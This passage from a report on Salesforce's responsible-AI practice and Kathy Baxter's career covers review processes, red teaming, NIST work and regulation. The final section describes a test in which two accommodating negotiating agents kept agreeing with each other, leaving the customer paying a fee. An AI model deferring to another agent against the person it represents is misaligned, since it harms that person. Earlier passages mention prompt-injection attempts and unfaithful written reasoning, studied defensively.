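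The model describes how ethics teams grew at a few rich companies, but it includes no evidence that firms at the fourth stage do less harm than firms at the second. Its rule on independence is also hard to follow fully in-house, because even if a company leaves revenue out of an ethicist's targets, it still sets her budget and its executives decide what to launch.

### Guidelines for generative AI

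Einstein's early features mostly produced scores and recommendations. Generative AI writes text, code and images, so it can also invent facts or imitate material whose owners never agreed to its use. Goldman and Baxter responded to these risks in February 2023 with five guidelines, published as Salesforce's *Generative AI* (2023). The guidelines supplement the Trusted AI Principles.

1. Accuracy: let customers train models on their own data, tell users when an answer is uncertain, and help them check it, for example by citing sources.
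2. Safety: test for bias and toxic output, protect personal information, and send generated code to a test environment before it can reach a live system.
3. Honesty: obtain consent for training data, and disclose when an AI has produced content by itself.
4. Empowerment: automate fully where that is best, but keep people in charge where a task needs human judgment.
5. Sustainability: use smaller models where they work as well, to reduce carbon emissions.

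The guidelines on accuracy also suggest having a model show its reasoning step by step. This is a weaker check than a source, because a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer.

That June, Baxter and Schlesinger turned the guidelines into advice for managers in *Managing the Risks of Generative AI*, an article for *Harvard Business Review*. As SwissCognitive's *Managing the Risks of Generative AI* (2023) summarises it, companies should use data that they collected themselves or that customers chose to give them, keep it up to date and well labelled, have a person review the output, test repeatedly and ask for feedback. Most of this would have been good advice for older models too. Human review is the hardest part to keep up, since companies buy generative AI largely to save their employees' time.

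### Agents and the Trusted AI Review

Salesforce's next AI product, Agentforce, lets customers set up agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. The company kept the five headings but adapted what they cover. Accuracy, for instance, now includes restricting an agent to defined topics, each with its own instructions and permitted actions.

Salesforce's *Trusted AI and Agents Impact Report* (2025) describes a much more formal review than the one Baxter outlined to Radical AI. The Responsible AI & Tech team runs the review, and Fiddler AI's *Managing the Risks of Generative AI* lists Baxter as the team's Principal Architect.

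1. A product team submits a request and answers questions about possible risks. The reviewers score the answers and give priority to high-risk products.
2. A reviewer studies the product's uses, technology and audience, then rates each risk with and without safeguards.
3. The two teams agree on safeguards, and a separate testing team checks them where necessary.
4. Reviewers file unresolved problems as "bugs" in the system engineers already use for software faults. Each has an owner, a severity score and a deadline, and can delay or block a launch.

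The last step is close to the fourth stage of the maturity model. It also deals with the apathy Baxter complained of, because a bug stays on the list until someone closes it, even if engineers forget a presentation they agreed with.

One of the report's cases is an agent that emails potential customers, answers common questions and books calls. The reviewers considered what would happen if someone swore at it, asked about religious dress, requested another customer's data or tried to trick it into ignoring its instructions. The agent identifies itself as an AI and passes unfamiliar questions to a person. By default, it delays its emails so that a sales manager can read them first.

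This last safeguard had a serious weakness. The software stored each message in the recipient's record, so a manager had no overall view of what the agent was sending. Salesforce acknowledged this and said that dashboards were in development, but recording an ethics problem in one version and leaving it for the next looks very much like ethical debt.

Salesforce's Einstein Trust Layer, a set of protections between customers' data and outside language models, can replace personal details with placeholders before sending a request. Another limit is that Salesforce has disabled this masking for agents, according to a footnote.

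Salesforce's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), which the company submitted to an international reporting scheme, gives some test results. By September 2024 its teams had completed 19 internal and two external rounds of red teaming, in which testers attack a system to make it misbehave. The teams cut toxic, biased or unsafe outputs by 35 percent in a marketing feature, and helped a partner company reduce biased outputs from 69 percent to 4 percent. About two-thirds of the bad outputs in the marketing feature remained, and the improvement is hard to judge without the original rate. The partner company's rates probably come from prompts designed to provoke bias, since few companies would use a feature that gave biased answers two times out of three.

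Salesforce told the scheme that it tests the agents on non-confidential data before launch. Customers then run them on their own records, which brings back the problem Baxter described in 2019. Customers get a log of each AI transaction and can report bad answers, but Salesforce leaves much of the post-launch monitoring she recommends to them.

Salesforce published its second annual report, *Trust in the Era of Agents*, in May 2026. The company reported that it had reviewed more than 370 internal uses of AI and more than 240 customer features before deployment during its 2026 fiscal year. These totals show how much the practice has grown since Baxter did the work alone, but not how many features the reviewers changed or stopped. Salesforce also highlighted a rule that customers may not use its AI to give people individual medical, legal or financial advice unless a qualified professional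 has reviewed the advice.

Outsiders now do some of the checking. Salesforce hired testers for two of its tools for programmers and an experimental image model, and Agentforce, Slack AI and the company's AI platform were certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The standard covers a company's procedures for handling risk, so a certificate does not prove that a particular agent is fair. Wright's article on the maturity model is a summary, not an audit of Salesforce's practice.

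Salesforce says on its current page about the Office's work that people remain responsible for final decisions on higher-impact actions, and that customers can adjust the safeguards to their own tolerance for risk. The customer therefore makes the final choice, as with the ZIP codes. Baxter's newest article that Salesforce lists is about agents that negotiate and trade with other companies' agents, where a review of one company's agent cannot cover the other company's.

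## Advisory posts, public positions and present role

Besides her internal reviews at Salesforce, Baxter has worked on standards and tests that other companies can use, through Salesforce's government affairs team and on advisory bodies in the United States and Singapore. Her biographies list these posts but contain little detail about her work in them, though she has described one, a fellowship at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in an interview.

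### The NIST fellowship

NIST is the US agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Congress told it to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and it released the final version in January 2023, according to Time's profile of the engineer who led the work, *Elham Tabassi*. Under the framework's four functions, a company decides who is responsible (govern), works out what a system is for and whom it could harm (map), tests for those harms (measure), and chooses which risks to deal with first (manage).

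Baxter read a draft of NIST's framework during the public comment period. In Tech Brew's *Salesforce’s principal AI ethicist on the state of AI regulation worldwide* (2024), she recalled thinking, "Oh, my God, this thing isn't usable." She told NIST that if a highly motivated expert could not use the framework, people who were neither motivated nor expert had no chance. By her account, nobody from industry was working on it, so she became the first fellow from outside academia to do so. NIST had to create a new job code for her and did not pay her.

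She considered the published framework "significantly more usable" than the draft, and she also gave NIST extensive feedback on its 2024 supplement on generative AI. But she was a reviewer and adviser, and she didn't point to any passage that changed because of her. NIST issued the framework under its own name after taking comments from many people, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement was due to her.

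In July 2024, Baxter told Tech Brew that she was finishing the second year of her fellowship and would spend a third on ARIA, a NIST program for testing AI. ARIA would have suited a user researcher, since it includes trials with ordinary users as well as tests of the model alone. But Salesforce's *Kathy Baxter, Principal Architect, Responsible AI & Tech*, a press biography last updated on November 1, 2024, already describes the fellowship as over, so the third year either never began or was very short. One online profile dates the fellowship from October 2022 to September 2024, which is consistent with this. If those dates are right, Baxter had been a fellow for less than four months when the framework came out, and some of her influence on it probably came from her earlier comments.

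Salesforce has cited its staff's work with NIST as an example of cooperation between government and business. A drawback is that Baxter, an employee of a company that sells AI, was advising on guidance that such companies use to show they are careful. But without advisers like her, NIST might have published guidance that no product team could follow.

### EqualAI, Singapore and the World Economic Forum

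EqualAI is an American nonprofit that works to reduce unconscious bias in AI. It appointed Baxter to its board on July 26, 2022, and expected her to help it grow, find partners and keep its work with member companies in line with good practice, according to EqualAI's *Kathy Baxter, Principal Architect of Ethical AI Practice for Salesforce* (2022). She had already taught in its badge program, a course on AI governance for senior executives. She was also a guest on its podcast, *In AI We Trust?*, where the hosts asked her how a company can make sure an AI product is safe to launch.

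Her biographies differ on whether she is still on EqualAI's board. EqualAI's *Leadership* page, which gives her older job title, lists her as a board member, separately from the organisation's senior advisors. The World Economic Forum's Japanese site also puts her on the board, but its main site calls her a senior advisor. The main site's biography is probably the later of the two, because its heading gives her newer title of vice president. She seems to have moved from the board to an advisory role around 2025.

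Baxter has held posts with two bodies in Singapore. She was a member of one, the government's Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data, by July 2022. At the council's first meeting, in 2018, members discussed a paper on responsible AI by the country's data protection regulator and asked for wider consultation, as Biometric Update's *Singapore Advisory Council calls for broader consultation for AI governance* reported.

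The AI Verify Foundation, which Singapore launched in June 2023, develops open-source tools for testing AI. According to SCAI's *Shameek KUNDU* (2025), a conference biography of its director, the foundation belongs entirely to the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency. Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation to shape the future of international AI* (2023) lists seven "premier members" that guide the foundation: IMDA, Salesforce, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat and Aicadium, the AI centre of a Singaporean state investor. Most of these companies sell AI, so they help design tests that their own products may have to pass. Because the tools are open source, outsiders can at least inspect them.

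Baxter wrote Salesforce's statement for IMDA's document on the foundation. She argued that open-source tools would create a level playing field and let experienced companies share what they had learned. Salesforce's 2024 biography lists her with both Singaporean bodies, while the later Forum biography mentions only an "AI Verify Foundation Advisory Council". She may have left the government's council, or the later biography may combine the two names by mistake. The two bodies were still separate in April 2025, when the foundation's director was serving on the government's council.

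Baxter served on the World Economic Forum's Global Future Council for data equity, which concerns whom data represents and who benefits from it. The Forum's Global Future Councils are groups of experts who advise it on a subject for a fixed term. Her membership had ended by November 2024, and she later joined the council on data frontiers. Her biographies list no writing by her for either council.

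### Regulation

Baxter told Radical AI in 2020 that it is always better if people do the right thing without a law, but that agreed rules protect everyone. In 2021, she told VentureBeat that regulation was needed to stop irresponsible companies from "racing to the ethical bottom". Such a race can start when testing costs money and buyers cannot tell whether a company has done it. A company that skips the tests can launch sooner or charge less, and so take business from careful competitors. A law that requires everyone to test removes this advantage.

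Her case for regulation is hard to reconcile with her view that companies can do well and do good without having to choose. If responsible behavior were always profitable, careless companies would lose customers and there would be little need for a law. The two views are compatible if responsibility is profitable only in the long run, or only in some businesses. Salesforce sells to companies with reputations to protect, while an app funded by advertising has more to gain by keeping people on it, whatever the effect on them. Baxter criticised this incentive in the same podcast, complaining that tech companies reward their staff for clicks and time spent in a product.

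By 2024 she wanted a federal privacy law because "if you don't have data ethics, you can't have AI ethics." Salesforce also supported such a law, but Congress did not pass one that year. She also wanted countries to agree on a common core of AI rules, perhaps 80 percent of the total, and to list separately what each region adds. A company could then build its products to meet the core rules and check the list before entering a new market.

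The 80 percent figure was a rough guess, and the remaining rules may include the most difficult ones. Baxter gave the example of Malaysia, which she said required that models produce nothing against the monarchy or Islam. A company that values free expression can't treat that as a routine compliance requirement.

She was more cautious about SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety measures from developers of the most powerful AI models. She praised State Senator Scott Wiener for being bold and said the bill's wording needed to be more specific, but did not say whether it should pass. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

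Baxter noted that the bill covered only models above a certain threshold of computing power, whereas most regulation is based on what people use a system for. She advises companies to pay particular attention to decisions with "legal or similarly significant impact", a phrase she took from European privacy law. The argument for regulating by use is that a small model that decides who gets a loan can do more damage than a large one that writes advertisements. However, a rule based on intended uses could miss a very capable model that is dangerous in ways its developer never intended, which is the argument for a computing threshold.

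### Who is responsible

Baxter thinks the makers of a technology, the organisations that deploy it and lawmakers share responsibility for its effects. She gave Radical AI the example of facial recognition in apartment buildings. In expensive buildings, she said, the cameras point outward at strangers, while in public housing they often point inward at the residents. Both may use the same software. Its maker decides what safeguards to build in, the landlord decides whom to watch, and lawmakers can forbid some uses altogether. She was encouraged that cities and states had begun to do so, and mentioned an Illinois law on AI in hiring.

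When several parties are responsible, each can blame the others. In a later *Harvard Business Review* article, which Salesforce summarised in its *Futures* magazine, Baxter and Schlesinger list this problem, which they call "responsibility gaps", as one of four things that will undermine trust in AI agents. The others are poor data, the lack of a human in the loop, and "integration and amplification", which presumably means that an agent connected to many systems can spread a mistake through all of them.

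In an undated profile by The Female Quotient, an organisation that promotes women in business, Baxter says humans must stay involved with AI "to question, validate, and guide its outputs." People need more than the right to object, because someone who sees only an AI's answer has little basis for questioning it.

In 2024, Baxter told Tech Brew that company directors should hear from the security, privacy, user research and ethics teams, and read model cards or impact assessments before board meetings. She said they should also know every high-risk use of AI in the company, and ask whether the data each one uses is accurate and people consented to its use.

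### Diversity in technology

For years Baxter took part in recruiting events and taught courses to help people from underrepresented groups reach senior positions. She told VentureBeat in 2021 that she had stopped because she no longer believed these efforts dealt with the main cause of tech's lack of diversity. In her view, recruiting events are based on the assumption that there are too few candidates, and the courses make people who face bias responsible for overcoming it. She thinks the most serious cause is bias among those who decide whom to hire, how to treat employees and whom to promote.

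She based this on her experience and gave no figures. The courses do support her claim, because they were for levels at which companies had seen a large drop in the number of minority employees. A shortage of applicants cannot explain why people already at a company fail to advance. Bias is one possible reason, but people also leave for better offers or because of long hours. A company can also have both too few candidates and biased managers, in which case recruiting would still help.

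Baxter now tries to influence decisions directly. She asks for a wide field of candidates, raises bias in hiring and promotion discussions, and brings junior experts into meetings and email threads. If a team wants to name another project after a male scientist, she suggests a woman's name or a neutral one. She calls this "calling people in, not out." This approach depends on her being present, so she also wants more women, LGBTQ+ people and people of color in government and company leadership.

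### General AI and present harms

When Radical AI asked in 2020 whether society trusted AI, Baxter said people often pictured the Terminator or a general intelligence, and "we're a long way off from that." She was much more concerned about AI that people don't notice, such as the software in a phone or a surveillance camera, or AI used in decisions about medical treatment, parole and welfare benefits. She said governments could use AI to get benefits to people faster, but often used it to look for fraud, which studies had found to be rare.

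She does not appear to have publicly revised the forecast. In 2024 she described many of generative AI's risks as those of older, predictive AI "on steroids", but said nothing about general intelligence.

The forecast that general AI was "a long way off" is out of date, although people still disagree about what counts as general AI. In 2020, companies mostly used AI to make predictions or answer simple questions. By 2026 they were using agents that write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and the most capable models could do difficult intellectual work in many fields.

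Her concern for present harms has held up better, since a biased parole decision does the same damage however soon general AI arrives. But she ranked present harms first partly because she thought general AI was far off, and that reason is now much weaker. A company or government can also address present harms while preparing for general AI.

In the same interview, she called synthetic media one of the greatest challenges, and she was right to worry about it. She had read about a method for spotting fake videos by checking for a heartbeat in the person's skin. She was delighted until she realised that forgers could read about it too. She said she did not know how to solve the problem.

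### Present role and latest writing

Baxter is a vice president at Salesforce and its Principal Architect of Responsible AI & Tech. She was Architect of the Ethical AI Practice in 2020 and its Principal Architect by July 2021. By July 2024, the practice's name in her title had changed to Responsible AI & Tech. She probably became a vice president after November 2024, since Salesforce's biography from that month omits the title, while the Forum's main biography and the Female Quotient profile include it.

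According to the World Economic Forum's biography, she develops research-based practices and teaches them to Salesforce's employees, its customers and the rest of the industry. In 2021 she and Schlesinger worked directly with scientists and product teams. By 2024 the practice had many more people for that work, and she spent more of her time with policymakers.

Salesforce's author page for Baxter lists her newsroom article on AI agents from different companies first, without a date. The article opens with the promise of a "revolutionary leap in productivity". Andrew Comstock, who runs Salesforce's MuleSoft integration business, wrote a separate newsroom article on the same subject, *Multi-Agent AI Is Coming Fast. Here’s How to Prepare* (2026).

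Comstock describes a test by Salesforce's researchers in which a customer's AI agent tried to return badly fitting shoes to a shop's agent. Developers train AI models to be accommodating, and the two agents kept agreeing with each other. They settled on the customer keeping the shoes, paying a 25 percent restocking fee and considering buying a second pair out of appreciation for the shop's "fair policies". Under Baxter's view of shared responsibility, the customer could have a complaint against the shop, either agent's developer, or both developers. Comstock wants companies to decide in advance what an agent may negotiate, which outside agents to trust, and how to audit the resulting deals.
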